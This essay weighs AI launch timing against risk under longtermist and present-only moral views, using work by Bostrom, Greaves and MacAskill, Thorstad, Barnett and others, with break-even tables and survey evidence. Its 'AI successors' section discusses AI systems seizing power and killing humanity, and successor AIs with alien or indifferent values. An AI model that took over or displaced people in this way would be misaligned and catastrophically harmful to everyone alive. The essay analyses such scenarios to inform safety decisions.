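Jones's optimal budget for AI safety nearly doubled when he counted one future generation. The total view counts every generation that could ever live, and there could be a great many. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied this view to the choice between speed and safety, and firmly favoured safety. But in his 2026 models, which count only people alive today, an early launch is often better.

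### Why a delay costs little in a long future

The essay starts with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. If each person lived for a century, over 10 trillion possible lives would be lost every second that nobody lived there. Simulated people would need less room. A computer powered by a star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. The loss would then be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

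Bostrom argues that preventing extinction would do much more good than speeding up technology, even though, on these figures, bringing technology forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost anything else. A delay removes a short stretch from a future that could last for billions of years, while extinction removes all of it.

Suppose that the future after a successful launch would last *T* years, each equally valuable. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of that value, and lowering the catastrophe probability by Δ gains a fraction Δ. The two balance when

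*D* = Δ × *T*

If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, *D* is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years. By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. In his 2026 model, a reduction of about two percentage points was needed to break even when the risk was 20%.

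Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds on any view that adds up what is good in people's lives, whether only happiness or also friendship and achievement, and that discounts future goods little or not at all. It does not hold on a person-affecting view. He had already seen that speed and safety conflict on such a view before he modelled that conflict in 2026.

### How many people there could be

Later estimates multiply the number of centuries that humanity might last by the number of lives per century. In 2013 Bostrom assumed a billion people on Earth for another billion years, each living for 100 years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a wider set of scenarios, which make up the other rows of this table:

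| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, for as long as it stays habitable (Bostrom) | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
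| Solar System, with digital minds | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

These are estimates of how many lives each place could support, and nobody knows whether people will ever live there. The expected number of future lives is an average over these scenarios, weighted by probability, and it depends almost entirely on the largest ones. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected number, while a 50% chance of having no descendants at all only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that a reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. To avoid resting their argument on speculation about space, they also test it with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

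Demographers' projections are far lower. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that if birth rates everywhere settled at a level as low as that of the United States today, births would fall from about 140 million a year to 20 million by 2350. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. Birth rates might recover, and the projection does not cover digital minds, which could multiply without anybody having children. But it shows that the future population could be small even if humanity avoids every catastrophe.

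### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism goes further than the longtermism defined earlier. It holds that effects on the far future matter more than anything else in our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill, who define the far future as everything after about 100 years, argue for this view on the grounds that the expected number of future lives is vast and that some actions available now can predictably make the far future better.

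The second step may seem doubtful because the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, which the world tends to stay in once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest case, and the lasting misrule discussed earlier is another. If the world could soon enter one of several such states, even a small change in their probabilities has lasting effects.

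To compare the size of these effects with the good that people can do now, they estimate how many lives $100 saves. For the near term they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000. The table shows their results for each estimate of future lives:

| Spending $100 on | 10<sup>24</sup> lives | 10<sup>18</sup> lives | 10<sup>14</sup> lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
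| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000. The 0.1% figure is cautious compared with the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The 1% figure is a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard evidence for it. Their argument also depends on a pure time preference of zero, since even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

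### Risks that continue after AI

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates leave out the many other dangers humanity would have to survive. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who worry about existential risk often put it at around 20% a century. If it stayed that high, the expected future would be worth only about as much as four centuries like this one. Removing all of this century's risk would add at most the value of one more, as with the single year of safety considered earlier. Even if later centuries were steadily better, so that the tenth from now was worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only half of this century's value.

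In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this to the population estimates. With a billion people on Earth, a constant risk of 20% a century leaves 4 billion expected future lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, and a risk of 0.1% leaves a trillion. For the Milky Way, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> lives remain even at 20%, but only because the calculation assumes a full galaxy from the start. At 20% a century, humanity has about a one in ten chance of lasting another thousand years.

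Settling the galaxy would also take time. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people start to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Under these assumptions, spending on humanity's survival does more good than spending on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

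Longtermists can reply that the risk is high only for now. If today's risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries like the present one, but less than three if the danger lasts for ten centuries. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon, because new technology made the risk high and later technology will be more powerful still. But he sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by managing the other risks, as Bostrom hopes a well-behaved superintelligence would.

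A second reply is that the risk itself is uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. If someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century but sees a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%, the expected future is about 1,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Continuing risk therefore makes the expected future short only if we are very confident that the risk will stay high.

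Thorstad's objection weakens Bostrom's figure of 10 million years more, because that figure assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the delay. If other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, waiting ten years loses about 1% of the expected future, however long that future is. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point then justifies only about ten years of delay. If the other dangers amount to 1% a century, it justifies 100 years. Safety is therefore still a reason for a delay that is long by the AI industry's standards, but not for an unlimited one.

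### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett argues that nobody can know what an AI policy will do over billions of years, since researchers still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30. Hardly anyone would support a disastrous war today because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Barnett would rather judge AI by its effects on people now alive, which he expects to be enormously good.

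Greaves and MacAskill accept that most distant effects are unpredictable, but think these effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out on average. A reduction in extinction risk is different because valuing it requires knowing only that there would be people and that their lives would be good on balance, not how they would live in a million years.

They take more seriously the related worry that people today may be missing something very important about how to help the far future. Someone in the Middle Ages with the same aim might have paid to spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that acting on the best available estimates is still rational, and that more research can improve them. This is a fair defence of the decision-maker, though it would also have defended the medieval donor.

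The far-future argument supports delaying AI only if the delay makes AI safer, and for an AI developer, that effect over the next few years is the harder thing to predict. Barnett doubts that a delay would help. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely and then fixed what went wrong. That method works well when people can still fix a fault after it occurs. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to fix it, so his examples support gradually releasing weaker systems more than launching superintelligence early.

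### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. If they are right, expected value may be a poor guide when probabilities are tiny, and strong longtermism may rest on a mistake. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

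Their first reply is that the alternatives are strange too. They describe a series of gambles devised by Beckstead and Thomas. The first offers a good outcome for certain, and each later one offers a slightly smaller chance of a much better outcome, until the chance is tiny. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must refuse one of the steps between them, turning down a prize of any size because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower.

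Their second reply is that the probabilities are not tiny for society as a whole. A cyclist who wears a helmet for a 35-mile ride guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls that fanatical. They estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would lower the risk from AI by ten times that amount. The objection is stronger for a single donor who gives $10,000, whose chance of making the difference may be one in ten billion.

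A developer about to launch superintelligence is even further from the problem cases. If waiting would lower the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, it has a one in a hundred chance of saving humanity. Small probabilities enter only into the estimate of how many future lives would be saved, because the very large estimates depend on space settlement or digital minds. Someone who distrusts those estimates can use one that assumes humanity stays on Earth and still have a strong reason to wait for a full percentage point less risk.

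### When living people hardly count

If the future could hold 10<sup>23</sup> lives, the 8.2 billion people alive today are a negligible share of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would save more expected lives than there are people on Earth. Barnett objects that using such numbers settles the question of delay before anyone has looked at the facts. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the ten-year delay. At the current death rate the figure is nearer 620 million, but that is still far more than 1% of the people alive today.

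Greaves and MacAskill claim that the benefits available in the far future are much larger than the benefits to living people, but they do not claim that the latter are small. They argue separately that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifices are fairly minor and no serious moral prohibition applies. Their main examples are where to give money and which career to choose. They deny that the argument justifies atrocities.

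A long delay to AI does not fit those conditions well, because losing a cure is not a minor sacrifice for people who would die during the wait. So one can accept that a delayed launch would lead to the better future overall and still deny that governments may impose a delay, however long. But the launch puts the same people at risk, and most moral views treat exposing someone to a lethal danger as worse than failing to bring them a cure sooner. Limits on what the living must give up therefore rule out waiting thousands of years for a tiny gain in safety, but they don't make it permissible for a company to launch.

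### AI successors

Since 2025, Barnett has also argued that the long future could still happen if AI destroyed humanity, so longtermists cannot answer him by pointing to the size of that future. A large asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, but AI systems that had destroyed humanity would presumably still be running, and they might build a civilisation of their own and spread through space. Barnett calls this "a catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people who died, but it would not end the long future. If so, the main thing at stake is the lives of people alive today, whom faster AI development could also save, and concern for the far future gives little reason to delay it.

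On the total view, an AI with a good life would count as much as a human with one. The largest population estimates already depend on digital minds, and Greaves and MacAskill think that the leading theories of consciousness allow for them. It would be inconsistent to count 10<sup>45</sup> mostly digital lives when measuring the loss from extinction but ignore the AIs that might replace us.

But the argument works only if the two futures are almost equally good. In a comment on Barnett's essay, David Denkenberger points out that even a slight difference in value between them would be enormous over billions of years. If the AIs' future has a fraction *k* of the value of a future under human control, a takeover loses a fraction 1 − *k* of that value. If *k* is 0.9 and the future lasts a billion years, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is still worth a million years of delay on Bostrom's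 formula.

Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, which would extend human control only briefly. Denkenberger agrees that humans will probably lose control eventually but says Barnett's reply works only if that loss is certain. If there is a 1% chance that prevention lasts, the million years become 10,000, before allowing for other risks during the delay.

The sign of the difference matters more than its size. If *k* is above 1, the total view favours the takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions that people might deny that losing control would be a catastrophe, for example because our replacements could be wiser and more numerous than us. There are two main reasons to think *k* is below 1 on average.

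One is that the AIs may not be conscious. Their civilisation could then be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", full of activity that nobody experiences. If there is an even chance of this, and the AIs' future would otherwise be as good as ours, *k* averages 0.5. Barnett thinks the worry rests on an unjustified belief that only biological brains can produce moral value. He may be right that computers can be conscious, but the systems that took over might still not be. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, adds that AI minds might be very unlike ours, with only brief flashes of experience or pain that stops only when humans approve of them.

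The other reason is that the AIs may care about little that we value. They could spend the resources of a galaxy on a goal that benefits nobody, or create vast numbers of workers whose lives go badly. Barnett points out that today's models behave ethically in the vast majority of conversations, and AIs trained on human writing may well inherit some human values. But this is mostly evidence that a takeover is unlikely. If one happened, the AIs responsible would have killed billions of people, so they would probably care little about the welfare of others.

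There might also be no successors. Toby Tremlett notes that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail and the computers would stop, so the comparison with an asteroid would be accurate.

Even if the successors flourished, their arrival would involve killing everyone alive. Human generations also replace one another, but children do not normally do so by killing their parents. On the total view, the successors' happiness could make up for the deaths. Most other moral views hold that killing people wrongs them, however well their replacements live. Barnett himself calls these deaths an absolute disaster, and he argues for speed because AI could save lives.

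His argument does change what concern for the far future recommends. Greaves and MacAskill already treat an AI takeover mainly as a threat to how good the future would be, since the number of beings might be huge either way. If AIs are likely to inherit the future sooner or later, then what they value and whether their lives go well matter a great deal. A delay helps if people use the time to improve the AIs' values and lives, and otherwise has little effect on the far future.

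### If the future is short or small

The case for strong longtermism is much weaker if there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Only spending on AI safety then beats bednets, so the case depends entirely on the estimates for AI. Thorstad argues that the main arguments for expecting AI systems to seize power fall short. Money helps with almost any goal, but few people would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Advanced AI may be held back in the same way. But AI safety spending is estimated to be 4,000 times as effective as bednets at this population size, so it would still beat them even if the estimates were much too high.

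If there will be only 30 billion future lives, the estimate for AI safety spending falls to 0.03 lives saved per $100, about the same as for bednets. The far future then no longer outweighs everything else, so strong longtermism fails. But spending on AI safety would still do about as much good as giving to one of the most effective charities, even without counting the people alive today whom a catastrophe would kill.

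Much of the case for waiting remains even if the future population is small. If 30 billion people are still to come, extinction would mean the loss of 38 billion lives, including the 8.2 billion people alive today. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, or 0.16% of that total. If every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points, compared with about 0.76 if only people alive today count.

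The reasons to prevent lasting misrule depend even less on the size of the future, and they also apply on wide person-affecting views. The claim that humanity should put most of its resources into protecting the future does depend on that future being vast. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

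## How the tolerable risk changes with the weight

Bostrom reached different conclusions about waiting in his 2003 essay and his 2026 models, mainly because he counted different people in each. One short calculation covers both cases and the positions between them.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

A year's delay costs about 62 million present lives that AI might have saved, while a catastrophe costs the 8.2 billion people alive today plus the weighted number of future people, *W*. At current birth rates, *W* is 132 million divided by the pure time preference, ρ. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe probability by more than

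break-even risk reduction = 62 million / (8.2 billion + *W*)

At 3%, *W* is 4.4 billion, so the loss from a catastrophe is 12.6 billion weighted lives and the break-even reduction is 0.49 percentage points. The estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth while it remains habitable is 10<sup>16</sup> people. With that many, counting the people alive today makes no visible difference to the sum.

| How future people count | Weighted lives at stake | Break-even reduction, in percentage points a year |
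|---|---|---|
| Not at all (present-only count) | 8.2 billion | 0.76 |
| Discounted at 3% | 12.6 billion | 0.49 |
| Discounted at 1.5% | 17 billion | 0.36 |
| Discounted at 0.1% | 140 billion | 0.044 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> people, all counted equally | 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.0000006 (6 parts in a billion) |

Moderate discounting gives answers close to those from ignoring future people altogether. Someone who discounts at 1.5% and also halves the weight of people whose existence is unsettled gets the same answer, 0.49, as someone who discounts at 3%.

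### Which way the simplifications err

The calculation assumes that an earlier launch would certainly have succeeded and would have stopped all deaths at once. Both assumptions overstate the harm of delay. If the launch carries a 20% risk, it has an 80% chance of saving the 62 million, and the present-only figure falls from 0.76 to 0.60. It falls further if new treatments take years to reach patients.

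It also assumes that everyone loses equally. That is nearly right if AI would give each person another 1,400 years, because an 80-year-old and a child would then have almost the same amount to lose. But if AI would add only 20 years to each life, someone who dies during the delay loses those 20 years, while the average person, who has 40 years left without AI, would lose about 60 to extinction. The present-only figure is then 0.25, so this assumption can also exaggerate the harm of waiting.

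Other omissions understate the harm of waiting. The people who survive a delay still go without better health and greater wealth for a year. Annual deaths will also rise as the world's population ages, reaching 123 million in 2100 on the UN projection that Statistics Times (2025) reports, so the later years of a long delay do more harm than the early ones.

For large weights, the most important omission is the risk from dangers other than AI. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which a successful superintelligence would remove, the break-even reduction rises by 0.1 percentage points whatever the weight. This raises the present-only figure modestly, from 0.76 to 0.86 percentage points, but it raises the figure for 10<sup>16</sup> people from 6 parts in a billion to one part in a thousand.

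### From the break-even reduction to a launch date

Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is now *p*, waiting another year lowers it by *p*/10, so a developer should launch once *p* is below ten times the break-even reduction. The table shows this tolerable risk and how long it takes to reach it from a starting risk of 20%, with and without the other dangers.

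| How future people count | Tolerable risk | Wait | Tolerable risk with other dangers | Wait with other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only count | 7.6% | 9 years | 8.6% | 8 years |
| Discounted at 3% | 4.9% | 13 years | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Discounted at 1.5% | 3.6% | 16 years | 4.6% | 14 years |
| Discounted at 0.1% | 0.44% | 36 years | 1.4% | 25 years |
| 10<sup>16</sup> people | 0.000006% | 142 years | 1.0% | 28 years |

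The wait changes far less than the weight given to future people. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> people multiplies what is at stake by more than a million, but it lengthens the wait only from 9 years to 142, because a risk that shrinks by a tenth each year falls to a tenth of its size in 22 years. Even the 142-year wait is doubtful advice, because it depends on safety research keeping up the same pace for well over a century, and nobody alive today would live to benefit. When other dangers are included, every wait is between 8 and 28 years.

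The answer is more sensitive to the starting risk. At 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, counting only present people favours launching immediately, whether or not other dangers are included. With those dangers included, discounting at 0.1% still favours waiting about 12 years, and counting 10<sup>16</sup> people favours waiting about 15.

### Discounting works in both directions

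People who discount later generations more heavily should be in more of a hurry. Raising ρ from 0.1% to 3% makes the break-even reduction 11 times as large, so waiting has to achieve a much larger reduction to be worthwhile.

When living people discount their own later years, the effect is usually the opposite. In the version of Bostrom's model that leaves out better lives and risk aversion, if the probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, a 3% discount changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the probability starts at 80%, the discount lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76.

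An impatient person cares most about the next few years. Waiting makes next year an ordinary one. Launching gives a 1 − *p* chance of a year that is *q* times as good, and otherwise death. Impatience therefore favours waiting as long as

(1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

and favours launching when the product is above 1. At a 20% risk, life after the launch has to be more than 25% better than life now before impatience becomes a reason to hurry. The break-even reduction in Bostrom's model behaves accordingly. At a 20% risk, a 3% discount lowers it from about 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points if AI makes life longer but no better, and raises it from about 2.0 to 2.9 if life also becomes twice as good.

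A person can discount their own future at one rate and the lives of future people at another. They can be impatient about their own old age and still count a death in 2200 as fully as a death today, and both attitudes favour caution unless life after the launch would be much better. Someone who longs for extra centuries of life and cares little about later generations has two reasons to hurry.

### The LessWrong exchange on thresholds

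In June 2025, members of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued about how much of the case for slowing AI depends on future people. The argument took place in the comments on MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.)

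Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that causing extinction is much worse than killing 8 billion people because the future is so much bigger. Another commenter asked why this matters, since on Habryka's own estimate of the risk, 8 billion deaths would easily outweigh the lives that AI medicine might save. Habryka thought this was far from obvious. He argued that if future people don't count, the priority is to make the present generation immortal, and building AI is probably the best way to do it. On that view, if the alternative is to wait 50 years while most people now alive die, one should rush ahead at any extinction risk below about 50%.

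He supported this with a table of death rates generated by ChatGPT, in which 49% of the people alive today die within 30 years. That is much too high, because it implies 200 million deaths a year between 2045 and 2055, well above the 123 million that the UN projects for 2100. If yearly deaths instead rise steadily to the UN figure, they add up to about a quarter of today's population after 30 years and half after 50. Habryka's 50-year example is still roughly right after this correction, but only about half as many people alive today would die during a 30-year wait as he assumed.

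Habryka also criticized the rule of slowing AI down only if each year of slowing cuts the extinction risk by more than 1%, which he thought people who ignore the future were in effect proposing. That threshold is slightly higher than the 0.76 percentage points required when only present people count. He argued that following the rule consistently would mean accepting at least a 1% chance of extinction every year, which would leave humanity only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

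Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the gambles would not go on forever, because he expects few other choices that trade human survival against much longer lives. Once people have made the choice about AI, the risk stops accumulating. This answers Habryka if there is only one dangerous transition, but not if companies keep releasing risky systems. A critic of Bostrom's paper later objected more broadly that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way and staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each taken one gamble at 7.6%, the tolerable risk on a present-only count, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving them all. This is a good reason not to adopt the present-only count as a general principle, even if using it once would do limited harm.

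Greenblatt mainly argued that the 1% rule would already justify far more caution than anyone now practises. He gave about a 7% chance that the world's response would come close to what the rule supports. On his view of the risks, even someone who applied the rule should probably favour a delay of about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability. During that time, people could use tightly controlled AI systems at or just below the level of top human experts to reduce ordinary deaths. He accepted that the rule would not support the much longer pauses MIRI discusses, and that it changes which policies are best.

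His conclusion depends on those views of the risk. A ten-year delay meets the 1% rule only if it removes at least ten percentage points of risk, which is impossible if the risk starts at 5%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the rule implies a wait of between six and seven years.

The two men ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka agreed that racing ahead as companies do now would be foolish even if future people did not matter. In that case, he would still support some slowing, but less forcefully, and would consider a number of slowdown measures harmful.

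### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Delaying AI sacrifices a lot for the safety it brings, and measures that sacrifice less can be justified with much less weight on future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the methods that US agencies use for road safety and pollution to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the chance of such a disaster from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American's risk of dying in one over that decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

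They list measures that the US government could fund for less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if all of it arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost.

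The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is nearer the truth. The package would break even at 0.062 points, or at 0.077 if only living Americans count. In Jones's baseline model, early spending on AI safety is less than a fifteenth as effective, so his case for it is much weaker when the risk is small.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if each measure would be worth its cost on its own. Paying to prevent one disaster changes how much it is worth paying to prevent the next. This effect matters for budgets of 15% of GDP, but much less for a package that costs under 2% of one year's American GDP, spread over a decade.

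Shulman and Thornley add a political argument that the usual longtermist case "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or hold back cures because the technology behind them carried a very small risk. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to ask governments for the policies that cost-benefit analysis supports, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much. Where living people are willing to pay extra for the distant future, governments could also fund projects such as refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation.

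This does not show that cost-benefit analysis supports delaying AI. The package costs about $1,200 per American. If AI could stop all deaths, a year's delay would add 0.76 percentage points to each person's risk of death, a loss worth about $53,000 at $7 million a life. The argument for funding safety research therefore depends much less on counting future people than the argument for a long pause does.

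### Deciding without knowing the right weight

A developer who is unsure how much future people count can sometimes choose between launching and waiting without settling that question. With the other dangers included and safety improving by a tenth a year, every position in the second table favours waiting when the risk is above 8.6% and launching when it is below 1%. The choice depends on the weight only between those limits, but the survey median of 5% falls in that range.

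One method for such cases is to take expected value across moral theories, by multiplying what is at stake on each theory by one's confidence in it and adding the results. This works reasonably well when the theories differ only in the discount rate. Someone who thinks 3% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right would calculate an average of 68 billion weighted future people and a break-even reduction of 0.08 points. That is much nearer to the answer for 0.1%, because the lower rate puts many more lives at stake.

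When the theories differ more widely in how many lives they count, the one with the largest count mostly determines the average. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the present-only count and 10% confident in a total view with 10<sup>16</sup> future people. The average number of lives at stake is 10<sup>15</sup>, so the break-even reduction is 6 parts in 100 million, and the 90% confidence has almost no influence. The two theories would have equal influence only if the person's confidence in the total view were below one in a million. Defenders of the method can reply that a small chance of being badly wrong often should change what we do, as it does when people insure their houses. But few people would base the timing of a cure for everyone on a theory they almost entirely reject.

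The sum also assumes that a life has the same value in both theories. If we instead put them on a common scale by treating extinction as equally bad on each, the answer is the average of the two break-even reductions, weighted by confidence, which is 0.68 percentage points. That is about 100,000 times as large as before, with the same confidence in each theory. Neither theory gives a reason to prefer one scale to the other. Oddly, on the common scale, discovering that the future could hold a thousand times as many people would hardly affect the decision, even though few discoveries could matter more on the total view.

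In the moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate over all decisions. This avoids adding up values across theories. Ten delegates for the total view could not outvote ninety for the present-only count. But they care far more about extinction than about most other questions, so they could trade their votes on taxes or hospitals for a longer pause. Bostrom suggested that delegates should negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide each question, so that small parties have something to bargain with.

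The result is likely to be a compromise, such as a pause some years longer than the majority wanted, but nobody can calculate how many. The number depends on the bargaining rules, on which other decisions can be traded, and on whether similar theories are grouped as one party or several. A developer with a single launch to decide has little to trade. If the delegates vote without bargaining, the ninety choose the launch date that suits people alive today, and the ten who speak for everyone else win no concession.

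## How much the public values future people

Bostrom thinks governments act more for the benefit of their current citizens than for the benefit of everyone who might ever live. He points out that they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the living, and often leave large debts to later taxpayers. Barnett similarly argues that if people cared deeply about future generations, they would save a huge part of their income for them, but most people spend it on themselves and their children.

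A critic of Bostrom's paper replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct as long as everyone now alive is happy to the end. Governments also plan for climate change over decades and for nuclear waste over centuries, which would be odd if only living people counted. A critic of Barnett replied that hardly anyone expects their savings to affect whether humanity survives. This critic thought people would clearly vote against gaining a few extra years of life in return for a much higher risk of extinction.

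Saving and public spending are poor measures of concern for future people. People may save little for their descendants because they expect them to be richer, not because of pure time preference. A government's budget for nuclear waste reflects the cost of storage as well as how much voters care, and governments facing elections every few years may plan less far ahead than their voters would like. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people directly how much they value future people.

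### Choosing between lives now and lives later

In 1994, the economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues reported how Americans chose between programmes that would save lives at different times. The typical respondent treated one life saved today as equal to six lives saved in 25 years, or 45 in 100 years. This implies a discount of 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% a year over 100. If 3.9% were the public's pure time preference, all future people together would count as much as 3.4 billion present people, less than half the number alive today.

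But people may prefer the earlier programme for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of a life. They may suspect that the later programme will never happen, or that better medicine will save those people anyway. In 2003, the researcher Shane Frederick put several versions of the question to 401 people and got widely varying results. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for the present generation. In one, they could save 300 lives in their own generation, or 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's, and 80% chose the even split. Anyone who discounted future lives even slightly and wanted to maximise the weighted total would have chosen to save the 300. However, an even split also attracts people because it looks fair.

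Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, tried to rule out this explanation. They added questions to a face-to-face survey run by the UK's statistics office, and nearly 10,000 British adults took part. One question offered three health policies that cost the same and would each save 6 million lives in total. Some respondents saw a version in which policy C treated the three generations equally, and others saw a version in which it favoured the later ones:

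| Policy | Millions of lives saved in own / children's / grandchildren's generation | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| **First version** | | |
| A | 3 / 2 / 1 | 13% |
| B | 0 / 3 / 3 | 26% |
| C | 2 / 2 / 2 | 54% |
| **Second version** | | |
| A | 3 / 2 / 1 | 23% |
| B | 0 / 3 / 3 | 22% |
| C | 1 / 2 / 3 | 51% |

Graham and colleagues found that about three in ten people chose the flood protection policy that did most for their own generation. They conclude that the public does not share the preference for the present that standard economic appraisal assumes. The Treasury's *Green Book* had justified discounting partly on the ground that people prefer to receive benefits sooner and to defer costs to future generations.

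The survey is better evidence against steep discounting than for any particular weight. Policy C was almost equally popular in both versions, even though the second version halved the lives saved in the respondents' own generation. Many people may have picked C as a compromise between A and B without comparing the numbers closely. If respondents had chosen at random, about a third would have picked policy A, and 32% did in the second flood question. The results on saving lives are more convincing because far fewer people chose A.

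The questions also covered only three generations, and many of the respondents' grandchildren were already alive, so affection for their own families could explain some of the answers. In the questions about saving lives, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to choose policy A than people who had brought up children in the past. This difference is weak evidence of how either group would treat strangers living in 2300.

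### Doubt that help will arrive

Law et al. (2024) separated distance in time from uncertainty by telling participants the odds. They ran six online studies with 5,095 Americans. In one, 489 people chose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and a varying chance of saving one person in the future. On average, they switched to the future person once the chance of success reached 58.4% for someone living 100 years from now, or 65.5% for someone living 100,000 years from now. When the future chance was then fixed at 50% and the present one varied, participants switched to the present person at 36.5% if the future person was 100 years away, and at 21.8% if 100,000 years away.

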